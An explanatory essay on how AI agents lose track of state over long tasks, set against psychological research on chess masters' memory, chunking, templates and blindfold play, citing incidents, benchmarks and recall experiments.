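# How AI agents lose track of the world in long tasks, compared with how masters play blindfold chess

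## What it means to track a state, and why blindfold chess tests it

State tracking means keeping a correct account of a situation while a series of actions changes it. People do it when they follow a card game, and AI agents have to do it whenever a task takes more than a few steps. Blindfold chess is the best-known human feat of this kind. The player cannot see the board, hears the opponent's moves, speaks their own, and has to work out from the words alone where up to 32 pieces stand. Masters play whole games this way, and in 2016 Timur Gareyev played 48 at once.

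AI agents can fail at tasks that look far easier than blindfold chess. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new sub-folder. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the command to create the sub-folder failed, but the tool did not detect the failure and went on to move files into the missing folder. A move command aimed at a missing folder usually renames the file instead, so the next file sent to the same place replaces it. According to the database's *Incident 1178*, Gupta reported that the moves overwrote all but one file. The tool lost track after one command, whereas a blindfold chess master can usually keep track for a whole game. Both had the same kind of problem, which was to infer the current state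 from a sequence of changes.

### State, context and horizon

The state of a world is the set of facts that, together with the next action, determine what comes next. On a chessboard it is the position. In Gupta's case it was which folders existed and which files lay in them. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, write this down as a simple machine with a starting state $S_0$, a set of actions, and a rule $\delta$ that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state:

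$$S_i = \delta(S_{i-1}, a_i)$$

Applying the rule once is an update. The starting state, the rule and the complete list of actions determine the present state, but someone still has to compute it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking as calculating the value of a system after an arbitrary sequence of updates, and treats plain retrieval as the special case in which nothing ever overwrites a fact. If a file never moves, an agent can find it by going back to the line that gave its location, but once the file moves, that line is false even though it is still there.

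An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, usually through tools such as a command line. After each step it receives an observation, which may be a directory listing, an error message, or just "ok". The model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, including the record of earlier steps. A scratchpad is text the model writes for its own later use, including the reasoning it writes before an answer. The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, so editing the same program a hundred times is a long-horizon task, but sorting a thousand unrelated emails is not.

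### Six moves and what they leave out

A very short chess game shows how much a list of actions leaves for the reader to work out. Chess programs commonly use coordinate notation, also called UCI after the Universal Chess Interface. It gives the square that a piece leaves and the square that it reaches. Letters a to h name the columns, or files, from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, or ranks, from White's side. White moves first:

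e2e4 e7e5 f1c4 b8c6 c4f7 e8f7

These moves produce the following position. Capitals are White's pieces, and N stands for knight because K is the king.

```
8  r . b q . b n r
7  p p p p . k p p
6  . . n . . . . .
5  . . . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K . N R
   a b c d e f g h
```

None of the six moves names a piece. To work out what stands on f7, a player has to know that a bishop started on f1 and follow it to c4 and then to f7, where it took a pawn. The player then has to see that e8f7 moved the black king to f7 and captured the bishop. The notation doesn't mark either capture.

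Black has also lost the right to castle, which no picture of the board can show. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and the rules allow it only if neither has moved before. Black's king has moved, so Black can't castle for the rest of the game, even if the king returns to e8. White still has the right to castle on both sides but can't use it yet, because other pieces stand between the king and the rooks.

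A player also has to track the lines along which pieces can travel. White's queen on d1 can slide along the diagonal to e2, f3, g4 or h5, because the first move of the game emptied e2. It cannot go straight up the board, because a pawn stands on d2, a square that does not appear in the game's move list.

Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, puts all this into one line:

```
r1bq1bnr/pppp1kpp/2n5/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK1NR w KQ - 0 4
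```

The long first field describes the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with digits for consecutive empty squares. The "w" means White is to move. "KQ" means White may still castle on the king's side and the queen's side, and the absence of a small k or q means Black may not. The dash means no pawn has just advanced two squares, which would matter for en passant captures. The 0 is the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is needed for a draw rule, and the 4 means White's fourth move comes next. A player could continue the game from this line without knowing the six moves that led to it, except that FEN does not record earlier positions and so cannot show whether a game is drawn by repetition.

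*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark built from ten million real games, divides the information in a FEN line into 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest. Its main measure counts a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels are right, because partial credit can be very misleading. Harang and colleagues describe a predicted board that differs from the true one only by a missing king. It scores above 98 per cent on square-by-square accuracy but is not a valid chess position.

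### Four failures that look alike

Suppose that White continues the game above with c4b5. The move is illegal, since White's bishop left the board a moment ago. An observer can see that something has gone wrong but not what it was. There are four faults that one needs to keep apart:

- Forgetting: a fact that the player once had right is no longer available. White knew that a black knight had gone to c6 and now cannot say where it is.
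- Wrong updating: the player had everything needed and worked out the wrong new state. White hears e8f7 and moves the black king, but still thinks that Black may castle later.
- Misjudging what is legal: the player has the state right and applies the rules wrongly. White pictures the board correctly and tries to castle with e1g1, although a knight stands on g1.
- Choosing badly: the player has the state right, the move is legal, and it is a poor one. The move c4f7 was like this. It gave up a bishop for a pawn, and no failure of memory need explain it.

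The illegal c4b5 could come from forgetting the capture or from never having worked it out, and it is impossible to tell which from a single move. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) ran into the same difficulty in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained language models only on moves in coordinate notation, then gave them the beginning of a game and the starting square of the next move, and checked which destination square they predicted. In their example, White has a bishop on f1 and a pawn on g2. If the model predicts g1 as the destination for the piece on f1, it has probably lost track of which piece is there, because bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may have lost track of the pawn. When a predicted move passes through an occupied square, Toshniwal and colleagues say the model may have lost track of the blocking piece, which would be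 a tracking failure, or may never have learned that the path must be clear, which would be a failure to apply the rules.

Experimenters can learn more by changing the information the player is given. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models choose moves from either a FEN line or the moves alone (Blindfold mode), with or without a list of the legal moves. The FEN line gives the current position, so the model doesn't have to track it. The list removes most of the need to apply the rules, so the result depends largely on how well the model chooses. Without the list, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking produced a legal move 90.7 per cent of the time from the FEN line and 43.6 per cent from the moves alone. This suggests that the model's difficulty was more with tracking the position than with knowing the rules, although the Blindfold prompt was also a much longer conversation.

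A blindfold chess master has to remember each move after hearing it, but a language model usually still has every earlier step in its context. If the model loses track of the state while it has all those steps, the fault must lie in finding the relevant ones or combining them, rather than in forgetting in the ordinary sense.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built an experiment around this point. Their agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to archive the unlocked logs, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The whole history stays in the context, and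 a program that replays it recovers the exact state of every lock.

When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, acted without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, and it stayed that low even when the experimenters deleted the earlier reasoning after every turn. So the agent failed mostly because it updated the state wrongly, and written reasoning helped by letting it work the state out again, not by storing it. Storage began to matter in longer episodes. With sixteen turns instead of eight, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

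Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the model's reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location, but this did not reproduce the benefit of the reasoning. An agent can have a correct record of the state and still take a forbidden action, much as a chess player can know the position and still misjudge which moves are legal. Both models they tested were small, and larger ones may handle such a table better. Knowing the state and acting on it still need to be tested separately. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for assistants that store facts about a user, scoring whether a model detects that a stored fact is out of date and, separately, whether it then behaves accordingly.

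### Why chess, and how office work differs

Chess makes these faults unusually easy to tell apart. Walker and Lyons point out that the starting position is fixed, the rules are deterministic, and the player receives every move without noise, so any uncertainty comes from combining the moves. A program can compute the true position after any list of moves and check an answer square by square. With coordinate notation, the task can also be stated precisely in mathematical terms, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) uses such a statement to prove how much computation the task requires.

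Simpler puzzles, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, are as exact as chess, but Walker and Lyons object that they are often so small or regular that a larger model can rely on shortcuts. Shortcuts work less well in chess because it has far too many possible positions to memorise. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of $10^{47}$. Models can still memorise familiar openings, so Walker and Lyons also test them on games of random legal moves, which soon reach positions that no human game would. Chess also has human experts, whose blindfold play psychologists have studied since Alfred Binet's work in the 1890s.

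Office and software work is rarely this tidy. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) classes software engineering and web navigation as partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the state at any time. *PABU* (2026) calls direct estimation of the full state "intractable and costly" across such varied environments, and has the agent track its progress on the task instead. The rules are often missing too. Harang and colleagues' method needs an executable model of what each action does, and they concede that less formal domains may not have one. A coworker or another program may also change a file between the agent's steps.

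Under these conditions the most that an agent can have is a belief about the state. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, use the standard definition,

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability that the world is in state $s$ at step $t$, given the history $h_t$ of actions and observations. For a blindfold player who has heard every move and updated correctly, the whole probability sits on one position. For an agent in a file system it is usually spread over several possibilities. Luo and colleagues stress that keeping the history does not by itself produce a coherent belief. They give the example of a household robot whose record has a microwave as both open and closed, so that it is unclear whether the robot should open the door before putting a mug inside.

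Unlike a blindfold player, an agent doing office work can often look at the current state. Gemini CLI wrongly updated its picture of the files when it assumed that its command had created the folder, and listing the directory would have exposed the mistake before any file moved. But looking takes an extra step, and an agent that is confident in a false picture has no obvious reason to take it. Blindfold chess cannot measure whether an agent checks at the right moment, because a blindfold player has nothing to check. Its results apply most directly to the parts of a task where the agent cannot or does not look.

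## Chess recall experiments: chunks, templates and long-term working memory

Psychologists first worked out how masters remember chess positions by studying players who saw the board for only a few seconds. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wanted to know why masters choose better moves than other players. He found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but he did find one in memory. He showed players a position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces on the right squares after looking for 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player barely managed 50 per cent. The weakest player was still about as strong as an American class A player, two classes below master.

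In the early tests, masters recalled real positions better than weaker players did, but they had no advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. This meant that the masters didn't simply have better memories, and that their advantage had to come from something specific to real positions.

### How Chase and Simon looked for chunks

William Chase and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, thought that masters remember pieces in chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of items that a person has stored in long-term memory and recalls as one unit. After White castles on the king's side, for instance, the king is usually on g1, with a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A master can remember these five pieces as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately. Chunks help because short-term memory, which holds what a person has just taken in, has room for only about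 seven unrelated items.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested the idea on a master, a class A player and a beginner. The master was apparently Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, whom they thank for a "masterful performance as a subject". Each player looked at a position for 5 seconds and then placed as many pieces as possible on an empty board. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

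| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 (62%) | about 8 (34%) | about 4 (18%) |
| Middle game, no exchange under way | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random squares | fewer than the beginner on real positions | the same | the same |

Chase and Simon added the positions in the second row because the master had complained that some of the others looked "unreasonable" and that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. He recognised four of the nine new positions within a second, but he scored about the same on those (83 per cent) as on the rest (79 per cent). So he was not simply remembering particular games. If familiarity helped him, it was probably with patterns that turn up in many games.

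Chase and Simon then needed to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They started with a copying task. The player rebuilt a position on an empty board, glancing as often as necessary at the original, which stood to the player's left. A camera recorded every placement. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Between glances, the player seldom placed pieces more than 2 seconds apart. When the player looked back before placing the next piece, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner.

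In the memory task, where there were no glances to count, they treated any pause of more than 2 seconds as a boundary. To check this, they recorded whether each piece and the next one placed stood on neighbouring squares, shared a colour or a type, or were related by one attacking or defending the other. Pieces placed less than 2 seconds apart tended to have several of these relations. After longer pauses, the relations were much closer to those between two pieces picked at random from the board. The pattern of relations at short intervals also correlated at 0.89 with the pattern within glances in the copying task, so a glance and a pause seem to mark the same kind of boundary.

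Of the master's 77 chunks with at least two pieces, 60 were ordinary patterns: pawn chains, castled kings, or clusters of pieces of one colour, such as a pair of connected rooks. Other evidence for chunks does not depend on timing. Frey and Adesman (1976), in *Recall memory for visually presented chess positions*, built up positions on a screen a few pieces at a time, and players recalled more when the pieces arrived in meaningful groups. According to Gobet, they also did better this way than when they saw the whole position for the same total time.

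Chase and Simon found that in middle games the master recalled both larger chunks than the beginner and more of them. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, and the master recalled 7.7 chunks per position against 5.3. If everyone has the same short-term memory, the master's chunks should be larger but not more numerous. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might be filling gaps from knowledge of where pieces usually stand. Such gap-filling is a problem for all experiments of this kind. De Groot had found that a player could get better than 44 per cent right just by setting up the average position from master games.

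### Chunking theory and its problem with interference

According to chunking theory, which came out of this work, a player recognizes a group of pieces through a series of tests, such as whether there is a pawn on g2, each taking about 10 milliseconds. The tests form a branching structure called a discrimination net, and each branch ends in a stored pattern, or chunk. The player puts a label for the chunk into short-term memory, while the chunk itself stays in long-term memory. At recall, the label leads back to the chunk, and the player recalls its pieces within tenths of a second of each other. Going on to the next label takes about 2 seconds, which explains the pauses. Learning a new chunk takes about 8 seconds, so a 5-second look is too short to store one.

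In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a computer program that recalled chess positions better than class A players but worse than masters. They estimated from its results that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Simon and Chase compared this number with the size of a competent English speaker's vocabulary, and thought that learning so many chunks would take at least ten years.

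The theory predicts that if the labels are in short-term memory, giving the player something else to hold there should push them out. This happens with meaningless material. People who read three random consonants and then count backwards for a short time forget most of the letters.

In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds between seeing a chess position and rebuilding it, and gave some of them a task to do in the meantime. Those given a task took longer to place their first piece, but Gobet reports that their overall recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even chess tasks, such as finding the best move in another position or naming its pieces, did not significantly reduce recall. Frey and Adesman showed players two positions in a row, for 8 seconds each, and then had them count backwards aloud for 3 or 30 seconds before telling them which position to rebuild. The players did only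 slightly worse than when they had seen a single position.

According to Horgan's summary, Charness concluded that players store almost everything they take in from a position directly in long-term memory. Chunking theory could not explain this, because in that theory storing anything new there takes too long.

When Gobet and Simon later applied the same 2-second rule to other masters, they found chunks of up to 15 pieces, larger than Chase and Simon had thought. This could help defend the theory, because a player might then need only one label to remember most of a position, and one label might survive some counting. But a group of 15 pieces rarely occurs twice in exactly the same form, so a master would have to have stored far more than 100,000 of them to recognise such groups regularly. Simon himself accepted that the model needed changing. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (Gobet and Simon, 2000)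 includes the interference results among the findings that had shown parts of the model to be wrong.

### The runner who remembered 80 digits

An experiment on remembering digits suggested how people might store new information in long-term memory so quickly. Chase and the psychologist Anders Ericsson trained a student with an ordinary memory to repeat lists of random digits. They read out one digit per second and lengthened the list each time he repeated it correctly. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, the number of digits he could repeat had risen from about 7 to about 80.

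The student was a keen long-distance runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into race times. The digits 3, 4, 9 and 2 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He already knew many such times and what kind of runner would achieve them, so he could link each group to something in long-term memory. When a group didn't make a sensible time, he often turned it into an age instead, so 893 became 89.3 years, a very old man.

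This coding can't explain 80 digits by itself, because seven groups of four make only 28. The student also had to remember the order of the times, which he did by planning the grouping before the list began. He combined several groups of four digits into a larger group, did the same with groups of three, and kept the last few digits in mind by repeating them to himself. At recall he went through this arrangement in order, using each place as a cue for the race time he had put there. Chase and Ericsson called an organised set of cues like this a retrieval structure.

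His short-term memory had not grown. With letters instead of digits, his span was back to about six. After an hour's session he could also recall more than 80 per cent of the digits he had heard, which he could hardly have done if they had been only in short-term memory.

The resulting account, skilled memory theory, has three parts. Experts encode new information by linking it to things they already know. They attach it to a retrieval structure, so they can find it again without a long search. With practice, they get faster at both storing and finding information. But Gobet points out that when items arrive as fast as one per second, an expert can use the structure only for the one kind of material they have practised.

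### Long-term working memory

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended these ideas into the theory of long-term working memory. Working memory is the information a person keeps available during a task, and in most theories its capacity is small and fixed. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts can expand it within their own field by storing most of the information in long-term memory and keeping only the cues needed to retrieve it in short-term memory. On this view, an interruption does little harm because the information is still in long-term memory and the expert can use the cues to retrieve it.

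An expert can store information in two ways, and may use both at once. One is to place it in a retrieval structure, like the runner's arrangement of groups. The other is to connect new items with each other and with patterns and general knowledge the expert already has. In chess, according to Gobet, the retrieval structure represents the 64 squares of the board. The player attaches pieces to their squares and also links them to each other in a hierarchy. In the six-move game from the previous section, the player would attach a black king to f7 and a black knight to c6, and might also store that the king has been drawn into the open.

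This kind of mental board should also be easy to update, since a move changes only a few squares. The recall experiments don't test this, because the position stays the same between viewing and recall. The evidence has to come from studies of people who follow or play games without seeing the board.

### Templates

A year later, Simon and Fernand Gobet, a chess master, published a different repair of chunking theory in *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996). They showed players, ranging from class A to grandmaster, up to five positions for 5 seconds each, one after another, and then asked them to recall all of them. With more boards, players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces but more pieces in total, and the stronger players recalled more than chunking theory allowed. Most people can recall four or five boards this way with some accuracy. The players also did better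 with longer gaps between the boards, as expected if they used the time to store something in long-term memory.

In a further experiment one master, Gobet himself, trained for longer and eventually managed nine boards. He placed as many as 160 pieces correctly, with an average accuracy above 70 per cent. Like the runner, he used a private set of cues, a mnemonic technique built on associations such as the names of famous players.

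Gobet and Simon explained these results with templates. A template develops from a chunk that a player has met often and in many variations, and it is more flexible than a chunk. Its core is a large group of pieces that hardly varies in positions of that type, and it has slots for what does vary, such as the square of a particular bishop. Slots can also hold possible moves, plans or tactical features, and some have a default value that stands until the player notices something different. A player who knows an opening well might have a template with its pawn structure as the core, and only have to fill in where the minor pieces are.

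Templates solve the problem of the 15-piece chunks. Suppose a core of ten pieces can occur with a bishop on any of four squares, a knight on any of three, and a rook on either of two. A player would need 24 separate chunks to recognise every combination, but only one template with three slots. Templates also explain how players can memorise positions so quickly. In this theory, making a new entry in the discrimination net still takes about 8 seconds and adding to an existing entry takes about 1 second, but filling a slot takes less than that. The player can therefore record what is new about a position within a 5-second look if the type of position is familiar.

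Gobet and Simon built the theory into a computer program, CHREST, which makes the theory's predictions more precise. For example, it predicts that players should recall only a few chunks, since a single template can cover a large part of the board. Gobet and Clarkson (2004) tested this in *Chunks in expert memory*, using both a physical board and a computer display. In most cases players placed no more than three chunks, well below the limit of about seven that chunking theory allows.

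### Where the two successors disagree

Template theory and long-term working memory theory both explain why counting backwards disrupts recall so little. *Functional cerebral reorganization* (Guida, Gobet and Nicolas, 2013) describes their shared core idea as experts using knowledge structures to move information into long-term memory quickly and reliably. The theories differ on what those structures are. In template theory, the player must first recognise a familiar kind of position. Long-term working memory theory proposes a mental board with 64 places, which could in principle hold any pieces on any squares.

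Gobet's criticism starts from this difference. Ericsson and Kintsch did not say how long it takes to store something in the retrieval structure, and he complains that this leaves the theory too vague to test properly. He therefore considers two readings. In the first, players store one piece at a time on the mental board, so to remember a full position of 32 pieces in 5 seconds they would have about 160 milliseconds per piece. The other experts Ericsson had studied needed at least a second per item. Masters can be faster even than 160 milliseconds per piece. In an experiment Gobet cites, they saw a 26-piece position for one second and correctly placed about 70 per cent of it, or some 18 pieces.

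Other results are also hard to square with the piece-by-piece reading. An endgame has few pieces, so a player with a mental board should be able to store them all, but Chase and Simon's master recalled only about 8 out of 12 to 15. Players' recall of several boards is also hard to explain, because Ericsson had said that chess experts have a single retrieval structure. A second position should then overwrite the first, unless the players rely on the theory's other way of storing information.

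In Gobet's second reading, players attach whole patterns to the higher levels of the hierarchy. This avoids most of these difficulties, but Gobet objects that pattern recognition would then explain nearly all of the players' recall, and the retrieval structure hardly any.

Ericsson and Kintsch answered in 2000 with a paper on the "shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots". The title attributes these structures to Gobet's own 1993 work, and they argued that he had read the idea into their theory and then refuted it. Gobet published a brief reply the same year. If Ericsson and Kintsch are right about what they meant, the calculation of 160 milliseconds per piece does not count against them. But their theory still has a weakness, because it gives no storage times for chess. Without them it can fit almost any level of recall, which makes it harder to test than the version Gobet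 criticised.

### Random positions again

Random positions are a better test because the theories predict different amounts of recall. If masters use a mental board that can hold any piece on any square, they should recall shuffled positions much better than weaker players do. Chunking theory and template theory predict only a small advantage. Shuffling destroys the large patterns, but a few small ones still occur by chance, such as two pawns side by side, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them.

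Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, put together the results of about a dozen experiments in which players saw random positions for 10 seconds or less. Stronger players nearly always recalled the positions a little better, although few of the experiments were large enough for the difference to be statistically significant on its own. After a 5-second look, masters placed 5.5 pieces on average and the weakest players 2.6. Chase and Simon's earlier study, which tested only three people, had found that stronger players had no advantage with random positions, and this became a textbook result.

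Twenty years later, Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect outside chess. They collected experiments in which experts and novices tried to recall randomised material from the experts' field, such as shuffled lines of computer code or random notes on a musical stave. Across 28 samples with 903 participants, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. They also found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the correlation to 0.29. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in recall associated with expertise, about 17 per cent before the correction and 8 per cent after.

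The effect is fairly consistent. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments, including those that reported too little to calculate a correlation. The correlation was clear in games (0.42) and programming (0.36), but not statistically significant in sports, which had only three samples. It was much larger in music (0.69), which Sala and Gobet attribute to the material. Some of the music experiments used only five notes, each with nine possible places on the stave, so even random arrangements often looked like something familiar.

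These results count against the idea that masters can quickly store any arrangement of pieces on a mental board, and against theories in which experts remember only the general character of a position, since a random position has none. They don't distinguish template theory from the original chunking theory, which predicts the same small advantage. They also don't rule out the version of long-term working memory in which players attach patterns to the retrieval structure, because recall in that version also depends on recognising patterns.

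In *Recall of Random and Non Random Chess Positions*, Lories (1987) gave players 60 seconds instead of 5 to view each position, and strong players recalled random positions better than weak ones. He argued that some process other than finding or building chunks must be involved. Template theory may explain the result, because a minute is long enough to learn several new chunks. According to Sala and Gobet, experiments with different viewing times showed that extra time improved masters' recall of random positions slightly more than weaker players', and a computer model reproduced this accurately. Long viewing times are therefore poor for distinguishing the theories, since all of them allow players to store new material given enough time.

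### What counts as a pattern

Researchers have also disputed whether a master's chunks are tied to particular squares, and an experiment by Gobet and Simon suggests that they are. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought a chunk was just a set of relations, such as a knight defended by a pawn, which a player could use anywhere on the board. He estimated that about 2,500 of these abstract patterns would do instead of 50,000. Gobet and Simon tested this by reflecting real positions, swapping left and right or White and Black. The relations between the pieces stayed the same, but players recalled the altered positions less well.

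Masters also seem to use more abstract knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes an argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang that familiar patterns cannot account for all of an expert's advantage. Their example is the "bad bishop", which is obstructed by its own side's pawns because several of them stand on squares of its colour. Positions with a bad bishop can look nothing alike, so a master who notices one learns something about where the pawns are without matching a particular arrangement. Template theory can partly account for this, because slots can hold strategic information as well as pieces, but the player must first recognise a familiar type of position.

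Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, re-examined chunks by comparing 25 players, rated from beginner to just below master, with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Each participant viewed and rebuilt each position five times, seeing it on a computer for 5 seconds each time. The researchers used a new method to identify chunks. They counted pieces as a chunk if someone placed them together on two attempts with no other piece in between, regardless of the pauses between them. Ignoring pauses avoids a problem with older people, who place pieces more slowly and so seem to pause more.

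Identifying chunks by repeated recall worked better than identifying them by pauses. Gong and colleagues used the chunks that people recalled on one real position to predict how many pieces they would recall correctly on another. Chunks identified by pauses accounted for 15 per cent of the variation, and adding those identified by repeated recall raised this to 62 per cent.

In real positions, the largest chunk averaged 4.56 pieces for the players and 2.60 for the non-players. In random positions, the difference was much smaller, 2.64 against 2.08, and not statistically significant. Higher-rated players tended to have larger chunks in real positions, with a correlation of 0.60 after allowing for age. This supports the central claim of chunking theory. A news report by Petrova (2026), *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, describes a recent study in which even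 novices handled real positions quite differently from random ones, so this kind of learning may start early.

But Gong and colleagues also weakened one of Chase and Simon's arguments. Chase and Simon had taken the many relations between pieces in a chunk as a sign of chess knowledge. The non-players' chunks had almost as many, 2.66 per pair of pieces against 2.81 for the players, since anyone can see that two pieces are next to each other or the same colour. In Chase and Simon's own data, too, the pattern of relations was almost identical for the master and the beginner. Players' chunks stood out only in relations of attack and defence, of which they contained about twice as many. Players also varied the order in which they replaced the pieces of a chunk much more than non-players did. The order changed between attempts in 82 per cent of players' chunks with three or more pieces, against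 33 per cent for non-players, which suggests that players had stored a structure and not just a sequence.

The study included no masters, and each person saw only two real positions at the 5-second viewing time, so it may have missed differences that matter at the highest level. It also cannot settle the argument between Gobet and Ericsson. Repeated recall shows that someone remembers certain pieces together, but not whether they learned the group years before, filled the slots of a template, or first linked the pieces when they saw the position. Gong and colleagues suggest separating these possibilities by tracking how a player adds to the same position over several attempts.

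## Blindfold chess masters: what they hold in mind and where they err

Recall experiments measure how well a player remembers a fixed position, but in blindfold chess the position changes with every move, and a player giving an exhibition may have to keep dozens of positions apart. Grandmaster Timur Gareyev holds the record for simultaneous blindfold games, having played 48 opponents in Las Vegas in December 2016. *Timur Gareyev and Blindfold Chess* (Knott, 2017) reports that he won 35 games, drew 7 and lost 6 in about 19 hours. Marc Lang had played 46 games in 2011, and Miguel Najdorf 45 in 1947.

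Most of the opponents in such exhibitions are club players. Hearst (2011), in *After 64 Years*, puts the average rating of Lang's opponents at around 1600, about 600 points below master level. In one of Gareyev's earlier exhibitions, on 33 boards, the average was 1363. Weak opponents are easier to beat, but their pieces are no easier to keep track of. Gareyev told a reporter that he could anticipate good opponents' moves, but that after an unusual move he had to slow down and think about the whole board again. Short games do make the task easier, because the player soon has fewer positions to remember. When George Koltanowski set his record in 1937, 47.1 per cent of his games ended in fewer than 16 moves, compared with 8.7 per cent of Lang's.

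János Flesch of Hungary played 52 opponents in Budapest in 1960, four more than Gareyev, but chess historians do not accept this as a record. Flesch reportedly consulted scoresheets, the written lists of moves that players keep during a game, and recited the moves of unfinished games aloud. Barden (2011), in *Marc Lang catches the eye by breaking world blindfold record*, adds that many of the opponents resigned after a few moves. Because a scoresheet lists only moves, someone who reads it still has to work out where the pieces stand, but no longer has to remember the moves played. A language model with the whole history in its context is in roughly the same situation.

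### What masters say they see

In 1894 the French psychologist Alfred Binet published a study of blindfold chess. He had sent a questionnaire through the magazine *La Stratégie* and other publications, and several of the strongest players of the day replied. According to Knott's article *Blindfold Chess*, Binet had expected players to keep something like a photograph of the board in mind, but their answers changed his opinion.

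Alphonse Goetz could not tell Binet which style of chess piece he "saw" while playing. He was aware only of what a piece meant and how it moved. To him, a bishop was "an oblique force". Stanislaus Sittenfeld drew a position as he might see it during a game. The drawing has no recognisable pieces or squares, only rough locations with lines of force running out from them to show what each piece could do. Siegbert Tarrasch, one of the best players in the world, put more weight on the logic of the game. He said a game's history was easier to remember than a short poem because its events were logically connected.

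Alexander Alekhine gave a similar account in 1925 to the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède, two years before he became world champion. Hearst (2009), in *Studying Alekhine’s Memory and Blindfold Chess Imagery*, reports that Alekhine saw only an indistinct, colourless surface with vague divisions. He did not picture the pawns when choosing a move, but he knew where they were. In Claparède’s memory tests, Alekhine did no better than an average person with words, shapes and objects. But after looking for 15 seconds at 12 chess pieces on random squares, he rebuilt the position exactly, while Claparède and two assistants each placed three or four pieces correctly.

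Alekhine's score is far above the average of 5.5 pieces that masters placed from random positions in later experiments. But he had three times as long to look, and one trial with one exceptional player isn't enough to show how masters in general remember random positions.

Masters also seem to have only part of the board in view at any time. Edward Lasker, who relayed the moves in one of Alekhine's exhibitions, wrote that a player rarely has more than eight or nine squares in focus. De Groot distinguished between knowing a position, meaning that the player feels able to reconstruct it, and having a complete picture of it in mind. Knott thinks strong players mostly do the first, building as much of the image as they need for the next move and knowing they can recreate the rest.

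All this comes from players describing their own thinking, and people can be wrong about how their minds work. Psychologists needed experiments to test these descriptions.

### Saariluoma's experiments

The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma began such experiments almost a century after Binet. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2005) reviews his findings. In the work he published in 1991, players followed one or several games without seeing the positions. They either heard the moves in ordinary chess notation or saw them one at a time on a computer screen. In some conditions they also had to do a second task.

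In one comparison, masters remembered the position almost perfectly when the moves came from a real game, and they did very well when the moves were random but legal. Their performance dropped drastically when the moves were random and could break the rules.

Saariluoma took this as evidence that blindfold players rely on chunks. A game of random legal moves drifts slowly from familiar positions, so a master can keep recognising parts of the board for some time. Illegal moves can put any piece anywhere, so familiar patterns soon disappear. The result fits poorly with the idea that masters keep a mental board with a place for any piece on any square. On such a board, an illegal move should be about as easy to record as a legal one, since the player only has to move one piece to another square. Legal moves may also help because a player who is unsure what stands on a square can often work it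 out from the rules.

Saariluoma used the second tasks to find out which kind of short-term memory the players needed. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's theory, working memory has one part for words and another for images and locations. If two tasks need the same part, people should do worse when they do both at once. Blindfold players depended mainly on the part for images and locations, called visuo-spatial working memory, and made little use of the verbal part. This is surprising because they usually receive the moves as words.

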